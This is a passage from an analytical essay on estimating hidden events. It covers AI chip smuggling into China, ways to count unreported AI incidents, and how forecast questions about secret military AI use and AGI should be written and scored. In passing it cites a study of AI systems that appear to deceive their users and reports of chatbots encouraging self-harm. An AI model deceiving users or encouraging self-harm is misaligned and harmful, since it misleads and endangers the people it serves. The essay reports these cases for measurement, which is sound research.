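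| 7. Confirmed use | Reliable records, or an admission against the speaker's interest | Microsoft's records show that Israel's defence ministry used its AI services |

Claims about the same case can have different grades. The evidence that fighters used the Kargu-2 against Haftar's troops is grade 6, because the panel relied partly on confidential sources. The evidence that the drone's software chose a human target is only grade 3, and the manufacturer disputes that the drone even has a mode that would allow this. In the Microsoft case, the use of AI services is confirmed, but the claim that the archive held Palestinians' phone calls remains at grade 6.

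More evidence of the same kind does not raise the grade. Five hundred tenders for Nvidia chips make it very likely that the Chinese military wants them, but even 5,000 would not show what the military did with any it received. An investigator who has tenders should look for a delivery record next, and one who has found the drone should look for the control station's log.

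## How many cases go unseen

Even perfect evidence about known cases doesn't show how many remain undiscovered. Forecasters need to include those cases in a base rate. They can estimate the total by dividing the number of known cases by the probability of detection, but hardly anyone knows that probability for hidden AI. The fullest attempt so far is Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of American AI chips smuggled into China.

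### From allegations to a total

Epoch AI began by counting the chips that indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 described as diverted or missing. The total was about 282,000 H100-equivalents across 12 cases, and two cases made up almost 90% of it. The American indictment of three people connected to the server maker Supermicro accounted for 141,000. Megaspeed, the Singapore chip importer, accounted for another 111,000, based on about 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find. The smallest case involved a college student with six chips.

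Some allegations may be false, and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI left out shipments known to have failed. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. It also assumed that the reports as a whole were about 80% accurate, with a 90% range of 61% to 94%.

The last step allows for smuggling that nobody noticed. Epoch AI's median detection rate is 25%. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation:

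(106,000 from Supermicro + 55,000 from Megaspeed + 30,000 from the rest) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's own median at this stage is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It probably differs from the rough estimate because Epoch AI ran a simulation that drew random values from each range instead of using the middle ones. The rough estimate still shows how much the result depends on the detection rate.

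| Assumed detection rate | Rough total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The medians are almost identical, so the discrepancy affects only the lowest totals. At a detection rate of either 60% or 80%, the rough total is below the 282,000 chips in the original allegations, because the discounts for false and failed cases remove more chips than the unseen cases add.

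### A detection rate borrowed from tax evasion

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI says it chose its own figure partly based on detection estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smugglers also commit financial fraud. It also points out that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment. Customs officers who miss ten deliveries may learn about all of them when they catch the smuggler on the eleventh.

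The fraud figure matches a well-known result by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. The economists compared these companies with others and estimated that only a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. Even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds, so the true share is probably lower.

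The detection rate for chip smuggling could easily be lower than for fraud. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and the American bureau that enforces the controls is small. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases. The bureau's annual enforcement budget was $55 million.

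Large schemes are hard to disguise. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

If large schemes are easier to spot than small ones, it matters whether the 25% refers to chips or to cases. Suppose investigators find half of ten schemes with 50,000 chips each, and 5% of 1,000 schemes with 100 chips each. They have found about 5% of all the schemes but 43% of the chips. Dividing the known chips by the detection rate for schemes would give an estimate of 4.7 million chips, when the true number is 600,000. Epoch AI does not specify in its footnote whether the borrowed rates count offenders or money.

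### Counting the sellers

Epoch AI made a second estimate of the number of smuggled chips, based on the Chinese resale market. Newspapers had found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and multiplied them by the number of chips each sold. Its usual range for one seller was 204 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the United States had banned sales of the H20. It then scaled the result up because some users arrange their own smuggling, assuming that about 82% of the chips go through sellers whom reporters could find.

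The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide partly because the largest plausible seller handles about 60 times as many chips as the smallest, so a few big dealers could dominate the market.

Epoch AI then averaged the random draws from the two simulations, giving more weight to the diversion simulation because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this median is closer to the resale figure because averaging two lopsided distributions pushes the median up.

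Averaging also narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The narrower range is justified only if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons. If journalists and prosecutors both overlook deals that large Chinese companies arrange privately, both estimates and their average could be too low.

Nvidia, by contrast, has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The two descriptions are less contradictory than they sound, because the smuggled chips were, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

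### Why three similar estimates are weak evidence

CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk have made similar estimates. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figures from chips to H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
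| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | Both years | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates share many inputs, so the heavy overlap between their ranges is less reassuring than it would otherwise be. CNAS built its model on reports from six news outlets. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* took its 2024 figure from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of sellers, and its usual range for their sales, from CNAS. If the original reporters met unusually large dealers, all three estimates are too high.

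Errors can also pass from one estimate to the next. CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, including A100s, which are older and slower than H100s. ChinaTalk reported this as 140,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI calculates 103,000 from the same model.

Trade statistics are more valuable evidence because they don't depend on what smugglers tell reporters. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs statistics in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents through one country. However, trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

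ChinaTalk estimated China's total computing power in two ways. The first article added up legal, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented chips and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated how much computing China's AI work needed and also got about 2.8 million. The two analysts worked separately and compared notes only at the end. Their agreement is better evidence about the total than about smuggling, because even twice as many smuggled chips would raise the total by only 16%, well within its margin of error.

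### When a new case comes to light

The Megaspeed figure has become less certain since April. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, reports that Nvidia now says it has visited more warehouses and found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia is right and none of the chips went to China, the rough total falls from 610,000 to about 435,000.

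Another report suggests a higher total. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, said she had helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these were Megaspeed's. If none were already in Epoch AI's list, all arrived by the end of 2025 and each equals one H100, the known smuggling, after discounts, would rise from 153,000 to 393,000 H100-equivalents. Dividing by 25% again would give almost 1.6 million.

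Applying the old detection rate to the new count would probably overstate the total. The earlier calculation already implied about 460,000 unseen H100-equivalents, and the new chips could be some of them. In that case the total would still be 610,000, and the detection rate would have risen to 64%. A case this large does make a high total more likely, but an analyst who never reconsiders the rate will raise the estimate too much with every new report. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro news alone.

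Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, but he did not say how many (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). An analysis published two days later by the Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the scale "remains unknown" (quoted in EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls*).

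### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Analysts can sometimes calculate a detection rate instead of borrowing one. Suppose one organisation lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 12 appear on both. The second organisation found 12 of the first one's 60 incidents, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all incidents, its 40 must be a fifth of the total:

Total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

Of the estimated 200 incidents, 88 are on at least one list and 112 are on neither. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many in the next catch are marked. Chance can shift the estimate a great deal when few incidents are on both lists. With 12 shared incidents, a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 140 to 300 for the total.

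The method has often shown that official counts are far too low. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of American police crash reports, cites research in which correcting French police counts of road injuries with a medical registry multiplied them by 3.4. According to the study, the two assumptions that fail most often are that the lists are independent and that every case is equally easy to find.

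Two lists that draw on the same news stories break the first assumption. Imagine that 200 incidents happened but newspapers covered only 80. One organisation picks 60 of the 80 and the other picks 40. On average, 30 will appear on both lists, and the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80, which is the number of incidents that newspapers covered. The other 120 had no chance of appearing on either list, so the overlap contains no information about them. Adding a third list based on newspapers would not help, because it would miss the same 120.

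The estimate can also be too high. If one list covers incidents reported in English and the other covers those reported in Chinese, few will appear on both. An overlap of four would give a total of 600. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops wider ranges for lists that are not independent. It cites studies that used the method to try to count heroin users and illegal marijuana growers, who have strong reasons to hide.

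### Nobody seems to have done this for AI incidents

No published study appears to have used overlapping lists to estimate the number of unseen AI incidents, although several lists exist. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 905 incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and 657 in the AI Incident Database. If 400 incidents were on both lists (an invented figure), multiplying the two counts and dividing by 400 would give an estimated total of about 1,490, including incidents on neither list.

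That would mostly estimate how many incidents reach the press. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that both databases rely mainly on news and trade media, so they resemble the two newspaper-based lists in the example.

Researchers who combine databases also tend to discard the information that the method needs. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of harm to children, combined cases from the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which came to 1,331 incidents after duplicates were removed. A table showing which databases listed each incident would let others attempt an estimate.

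A better pair would be a news database and a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as insurance claims, hospital records or the confidential reports that developers must now send to regulators. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects posts on X about AI systems that seem to deceive their users, concludes that without the developers' own monitoring data, nobody can tell how many such incidents go unreported.

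With that data, one list might be enough. *Counting the Uncounted* uses a single source and checks some of the records that its software had not flagged. An AI company could do the same with its logs. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations that the company's filter had passed and found two cases of misuse, they would estimate about 20,000 cases in 10 million such conversations. With only two cases in the sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 2,400 to 72,000. That range is wide, but it would be based on the company's own data rather than on a comparison with tax evaders.

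Overlap could improve the smuggling estimate too. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the $1 billion in chips that the Financial Times found on sale in China came from the Supermicro scheme. If reporters recorded the serial numbers of 100 smuggled chips on sale, and 25 came from shipments investigators already knew about, the detection rate for chips would be about 25%. This would not be a perfect sample either, because some smugglers copy serial numbers onto other machines and reporters are more likely to meet the big dealers.

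### How changes in detection create false trends

The number of recorded AI incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how likely someone is to record the harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) recommends estimating these separately. If use doubles and the chance of recording an incident rises by half, the count triples even if AI causes harm no more often.

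The unit of counting can matter even more. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described many cases at once, including one based on a statement from OpenAI about its users. The number of individual cases recorded rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of that increase occurred because OpenAI published a figure, which does not show how many cases there were in 2024.

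New laws also change what officials look for. Malaysia introduced permits for shipping American AI chips in 2025. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers declared as computer components at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second seizure in October. The customs gap suggests that much of the smuggling through Malaysia happened in the two years before 2026, although a chart of seizures would suggest that it began that year. In November the United States began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and two other countries, which will probably bring more cases to light even if smuggling declines.

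Reporting delays distort the most recent figures. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, dates the alleged Supermicro shipments to 2024 and 2025, but the indictment came in March 2026. Counting by indictment date puts the shipments in the wrong year, while counting by shipment date understates recent years because some cases have yet to surface. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) corrects for such delays by estimating how long reports usually take to arrive. If 40% of a month's incidents normally reach the database within six months, 20 incidents recorded by then imply a final count of about 50. The method also uses Google search data to adjust for changes in public attention.

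*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, suggests that journalists may stop covering incidents as AI becomes routine. It also suggests that this growing under-reporting probably outweighs the extra reports from greater public interest. If so, reported incidents could stay level while actual incidents rise.

A stable overall detection rate can also hide changes in which cases are detected. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used overlapping lists to estimate that official records included 62% to 81% of deaths and 53% to 72% of fatal incidents. The share of unrecorded deaths stayed fairly steady, but the researchers warn that large disasters may have become better recorded while the typical incident became smaller and easier to miss. Chip smuggling could change in the same way if prosecutions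 break up the big schemes and leave many small ones.

### False rankings of companies and countries

Incident counts are a fair way to compare companies only if their incidents are detected at similar rates, and they rarely are. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that news-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations. Among its 657 incidents from the AI Incident Database, Tesla had the most, with 39, followed by Facebook with 36. A hypothetical Chinese carmaker with four recorded incidents would have had about as many actual incidents as Tesla if the database were ten times less likely to record its incidents than Tesla's. Tesla's cars might also have driven many more miles, so even a complete count would not show whose software was safer.

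Case counts are harder to compare across countries than across companies, because the laws and the press differ too. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing only events that are hard to hide anywhere, such as deaths in crashes on public roads. This leaves fewer cases but makes detection rates more similar across countries.

### Reporting a range

Mengesha and colleagues describe uncertainty with a single factor. An estimate of 1,000 with a factor of three means the true number probably lies between 333 and 3,000. Epoch AI's combined smuggling estimate has a factor of about 2.4. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. The top of CNAS's range for 2024, 13,000 to 599,000, is 46 times the bottom, so it would narrowly meet their standard for giving an estimate.

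They also treat the number of recorded incidents as a firm minimum. This works when every record is sound, but not for the smuggling cases, because most of the 282,000 H100-equivalents come from allegations that no court has tested.

Sometimes analysts can give a range without guessing what the unseen cases are like. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen with the share of incidents that go unreported. Suppose 30% of reported incidents are severe and half of all incidents go unreported. The true share of severe incidents is then 15% if none of the unreported ones are severe and 65% if all of them are. With only a fifth unreported, the range would be 24% to 44%.

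Epoch AI's range is wide, but even its low end, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is more than three times the computing power at Horinger, so smuggling has mattered even if investigators already know about most of it. Smuggling was a secondary source of chips for China at the low end of the range but supplied most of the country's AI computing power at the high end. Knowing which is right would require knowing the detection rate.

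## How to settle forecasts about hidden events

A forecaster who does not know the detection rate cannot tell whether a past "no" means that the event did not happen or that nobody found out about it before the deadline. Forecasters therefore disagree about whether to predict the event or its disclosure. Generals and regulators need to know about the event itself, because a secret weapon does its damage whether or not anyone reports it. Disclosure is easier to rule on, but it depends on leakers, journalists and officials as much as on the weapon.

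### Why an accurate forecast can score badly

Suppose there is a 40% chance that an army will use a certain AI system next year. If it does, there is a 30% chance that public evidence will establish this by the deadline. If it does not, there is a 2% chance that a false report will convince the people who settle the question. (All three figures are invented.) The chance that the question resolves yes is:

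0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 13.2%

Over 1,000 questions of this kind, the average result would be:

| | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Event did not happen | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| Total | 132 | 868 | 1,000 |

Of the 868 questions that resolved no, 280 concern events that did happen, which is about 32%.

Forecasting platforms often grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better.

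| Forecast | Expected score, judged by the resolution | Expected score, judged by what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.186 | 0.240 |
| 13.2% | 0.115 | 0.312 |

The forecaster who says 40% is right about the chance that the army will use the system but gets the worse score. Anyone who learns from these scores will move towards 13.2%, which is an accurate forecast of disclosure and does harm only when a reader mistakes it for the chance of use.

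The same confusion distorts base rates. A researcher who looked up the 1,000 resolutions would conclude that such events happen 13.2% of the time, a third of the true rate. A forecaster who started from that figure and lowered it to allow for secrecy a second time would arrive at about 6%. Someone who knew both error rates could recover the true rate, since (13.2 − 2) ÷ (30 − 2) is 40%. The same calculation would give 19% if they wrongly assumed that 60% of uses come to light.

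### What real questions have asked

A question's rules can measure something different from what its title describes. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* is a market on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. It pays out only if OpenAI announces that it has AGI, and OpenAI also verifies the outcome. Traders put the chance of an announcement before 2030 at 44%. If OpenAI built AGI and kept it secret, everyone who had bet on it would lose.

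Other question writers have been more open that they are asking about an admission. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) concerned lethal attacks on people. A yes required a statement from someone "with authority to speak on the matter", and the drone had to have been "used autonomously during the attack cycle". An administrator voided this question, and the platform suspended a second version. The RAND Forecasting Initiative scored one month of forecasts separately. The crowd's final forecast for that month was 0%, but the question closed without an immediate ruling. That was a sensible forecast of whether the military would admit to such an attack, but it was not evidence of whether one had happened.

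A later question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), had a deadline of 31 July 2026 and used the date of the declaration, not the date of the achievement. If a government had built AGI in secret and announced it in August, the announcement would not have counted, but a false announcement in July would have, because the rules explicitly disregarded whether experts agreed.

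Forecasts about what a laboratory claims are much easier to settle than forecasts about what it secretly believes. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI* drew 107 forecasters and resolved no. *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025*, on Manifold, a site where most people trade with play money, could resolve yes only if someone revealed by the end of 2025 that a major laboratory had believed before October 2023 that it had AGI. It traded at 5% in April 2025. If a laboratory had held that belief and kept it secret for those two years, the question would still have resolved no.

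Questions about the event itself tend to go unresolved. Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* had 124 forecasters and a community forecast of 38%. By December 2024 it had closed but had not been resolved. Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?*, which stood at 11% in March 2026, accepts "credible reporting" instead of requiring an official admission. Even that standard may be hard to meet, since in August Small Wars Journal (2026) was still discussing what would follow "if" fully autonomous weapons were already appearing in combat.

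How a forecast question resolves can depend more on its rules than on whether the event happened. US forces used Claude in the Venezuela raid on 3 January 2026, according to press reports that began on 13 February. A question about this use with a deadline of 31 January would have resolved no. With a deadline at the end of February, it would have resolved yes if credible reporting was enough, and no if the military had to confirm the use.

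### Asking two questions, or waiting

The simplest remedy is to ask forecasters separately for the chance of the event and the chance that it is disclosed if it happens, so readers know which number they are looking at. The weakness is that the resolution tests only the two combined. Suppose one forecaster puts the event at 40% and disclosure at 30%, while another puts them at 20% and 58%. If both allow a 2% chance of a false yes when the event hasn't happened, both expect a yes 13.2% of the time and get exactly the same score.

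A later deadline helps to distinguish events that stayed hidden from events that never happened. If the chance of disclosure rises from 30% to 70% after five years, the question resolves "yes" 29.2% of the time, and only 17% of "no" resolutions are wrong. The penalty for stating 40% instead of the best-scoring number falls from 0.072 to 0.012.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people submit probabilities instead of trading, can settle date questions even if conclusive evidence arrives late, because it uses the date on which the event met the criteria. In May 2025, it opened one such question about when a G20 member will field lethal AI weapons that need no human decision to attack. The question can stay open until 2050, and the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was May 2031. But few people will work hard for a score they may have to wait 24 years to receive, and some events stay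 secret past any deadline.

Platforms can also reverse a resolution. Metaculus does this when the resolution was wrong given the information available at the time. That would not cover a question reasonably resolved as "no" if an archive opened ten years later showed that the answer was "yes". A question writer who wants such evidence to count should say so in the rules.

### Why annulling the doubtful cases makes a new bias

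Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when reports conflict or the available material doesn't address it, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question is faulty. It scores neither kind of question. This seems fair to forecasters, who lose nothing when nobody knows the answer.

For hidden events, though, discarding questions that lack proof can skew forecasts, because one answer may be easier to prove than the other. In the running example, suppose the platform ruled no only when there was proof that the army had not used the system, and such proof appeared in 10% of the cases where it had not. The platform would then score 132 yeses and 60 noes out of 1,000 questions and discard the rest. A forecaster who wanted a good score should say 69%, although the true chance is still 40%. Metaculus warns about questions that have no clear way to resolve no, and about the opposite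 problem, in which a high burden of proof tips the result towards no.

Random checks would avoid both biases. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that forecasters still have a reason to be honest even if there is only a small chance that anyone will check the answer. That works when the chance of a check does not depend on the answer. Leaks don't meet this condition, because a leak is far more likely to settle a question if the programme exists than if it doesn't. An inspector could meet it by picking 20 of 1,000 questions at random and investigating them thoroughly, but only if the inspector could see the army's records.

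### Panels that give a probability

Most platforms have little time to investigate. In its question-writing guidelines, Metaculus says it rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the time. For the most important questions, it appoints a "resolution council", an individual or group with authority to decide.

Polymarket, a large real-money market, relies on voters to settle forecasts. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, they may settle a market early when it trades near 99.8%, and may then accept a consensus of credible reporting without formal confirmation. This is sensible for an election but riskier for a secret operation, because the traders and voters have probably all read the same anonymous source.

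Machines can help settle forecasts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an automated system resolved questions with about 95% accuracy. That is impressive for public events, but when events are rare and hidden, even a small error rate can make most yes rulings wrong. For example, if an event has a 4% chance of happening, evidence emerges 30% of the time when it does happen, and false reports lead to a yes ruling 5% of the time when it doesn't, then four in five yes rulings are wrong.

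A panel would do better to state a probability than to rule yes or no. In the running example, a panel that knew the detection and error rates would say 91% when evidence had appeared and 32% when it had not. Those two answers average out at exactly 40%:

0.132 × 0.91 + 0.868 × 0.32 ≈ 0.40

If the platform scores forecasters by their squared distance from the panel's figure, their best strategy is again to state the true chance of the event, provided the panel judges the detection rate correctly. If the panel thought that 60% of uses were detected, it would treat a lack of detection as stronger evidence of no use than it is, and the best-scoring forecast would fall to 31%, which is still much closer to the truth than 13.2%.

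### Proxies that someone can move

One trader on Manifold wrote that if OpenAI achieved AGI "internally and keep quiet" about it, nobody could really make a market on it. The market under discussion used OpenAI's contract with Microsoft as a proxy. The contract covered only pre-AGI technology, so under the market's rules, excluding a particular advanced system from Microsoft's licences would count as a hint that OpenAI had AGI.

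The proxy was clever because a company might keep quiet in public but still enforce a valuable clause. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to invoke the clause whatever its models could do, and a trader on Manifold objected that executives might hint at AGI just to get out of the contract. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated and extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, so Microsoft might never be excluded even if OpenAI had met its own definition. A proxy that nobody involved can profitably change, such as the power supply of a data centre, is safer but usually less directly tied to the event.

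### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some economists try to score answers without knowing the outcome. The crudest method pays people when their answers match. Lehmann gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but expects others to see only a lynx. That person earns more by writing "lynx". Hidden events are by definition not common knowledge, so matching is poorly suited to them because it rewards people for reporting what they expect others to know.

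Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004 asks respondents to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% say that an army has used a system and the group expected 15% to say so, each of them scores the natural logarithm of 30 ÷ 15, or 0.69. Those who said no score the logarithm of 70 ÷ 85, or −0.19. The method works in theory because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do.

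There is some evidence that the serum makes people more honest in online surveys. But Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this general kind, found the evidence for them "sparse and weak", and does not yet recommend using them in policy or business. Most are so complicated that respondents cannot see how answering honestly would benefit them.

*Reciprocal scoring* is a simpler method in which forecasters split into two groups and each person predicts the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested a version of it in *Reciprocal Scoring*, with 1,284 people and ten questions about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told 423 people that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the outcome, and 428 that prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel with excellent records. The other 433 were offered no reward for accuracy.

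The first two groups were almost equally accurate, with median standardised errors of −0.53 and −0.52, compared with −0.34 for the third group (lower is better). On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than ordinary scoring.

This is the best experimental support for any of these methods, but every question was about something anyone could look up. Karger and colleagues admit that a forecaster with private information has a reason to ignore it, but reply that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. For a military secret, the chance per person might be 0.1% (an invented figure), so the whole team would miss it 95% of the time, and a forecaster who knew the secret would score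 best by leaving it out of their forecast. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers, or everyone could settle for a lazy guess.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) tries to fix the problem of private information. Forecasters report one at a time and see all the earlier reports. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of ending. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else earns more the closer their report brought the forecast to the final one. For example, someone who raised the forecast from 20% to 40% would gain about 0.20 points if the final report was 50%, and lose about 0.09 if it fell back to 20%.

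The final forecaster has seen every report, so that person's forecast is used in place of the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, begin with the same beliefs, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. The last two assumptions are the hardest to meet when AI is hidden. Forecasters who have read the same leak do not have independent evidence. And if an engineer with real knowledge moves the forecast to 95% but cannot show why, the next forecaster may take it for a prank and move it back.

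### When insiders trade

People with secret knowledge can make large profits in markets that pay out on real events. Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) describes an indictment alleging that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant, helped plan and carry out the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he had bet on Polymarket that Maduro would be out of power by 31 January. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* puts his alleged profit at more than $400,000. The charges include commodities fraud and theft of government information. The case was the first in which the US futures regulator alleged insider trading in event contracts. Polymarket says it spotted the trading and alerted the Justice Department (Fortune, 2026).

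Staff at AI companies could face similar charges. The law firm Debevoise argues in *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) that the same legal theories could cover confidential company information, which would presumably include the abilities of an unreleased model.

Insiders make prices more accurate, but a price jump the night before a raid also warns the target. Other traders will stop taking part if they keep losing to people who know the answer.

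Insiders can also decide the outcome of questions about disclosure. An engineer who has bet that a secret model will become public by June can call a reporter in May, and an official who has bet against it can delay a statement until July. A leak can still change the ruling on a question about the event itself, but only if the leaker tells the truth or forges evidence.

### How Canada scored its intelligence analysts

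Governments could run these tests with much better information than a public website has. But most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts from nearly seven years of internal Canadian intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa. Analysts had given numerical probabilities for 1,943 of them. Two outside experts on the subject then judged what had happened. On a sample of 50 forecasts that both judged, they agreed 90% of the time. The final set of 1,514 forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074, where lower is better, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the overall base rate.

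The experts could not give a clear yes or no for about 20% of the numerical forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main result. As a check, they added these forecasts back and counted each outcome as 25%, 50% or 75% true, depending on the balance of evidence. The score worsened only to 0.090. This is a precedent for a panel that rules in probabilities.

Vague wording, not secrecy, usually caused the doubt, so better-written questions would have settled many of these cases without more evidence. The study is a weaker guide to covert programmes, since many of its forecasts concerned publicly visible wars and alliances, and it does not report whether the experts had access to classified material. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, after translating words such as "likely"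 into numbers.

### A model question

The following question combines a forecast of the event, a forecast of its disclosure, a late second ruling and a panel that states probabilities.

*In 2027, will a drone operated by the US armed forces attack a person without a human having approved that target?*

Each forecaster gives two probabilities: (A) that such an attack happens, and (B) that public evidence establishes it by 31 December 2028.

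1. The attack must take place between 1 January and 31 December 2027. For A, it does not matter when it becomes known.
2. A drone is any uncrewed aircraft, vehicle or vessel that can move under its own power. The attack counts even if nobody dies.
3. Approval means that a person chose or confirmed the individual target. Approving an area, a period or a type of target is not approval, and neither is watching without stepping in.
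4. Any one of these establishes the attack for B: a statement by an official with authority to speak for the armed forces; a log or recording that two independent engineers have authenticated; or reports by two news organisations with different first-hand sources. Proof that a drone could attack on its own is not enough.
5. Three panellists, named before the question opens, rule on B in January 2029. If the evidence falls short, B resolves no, and later discoveries do not change it.
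6. In January 2029 and again in January 2033, each panellist writes down the probability that the attack happened, without seeing the forecasts or the other panellists' answers. The median is the outcome for A. The first gives forecasters a provisional score and the second replaces it.
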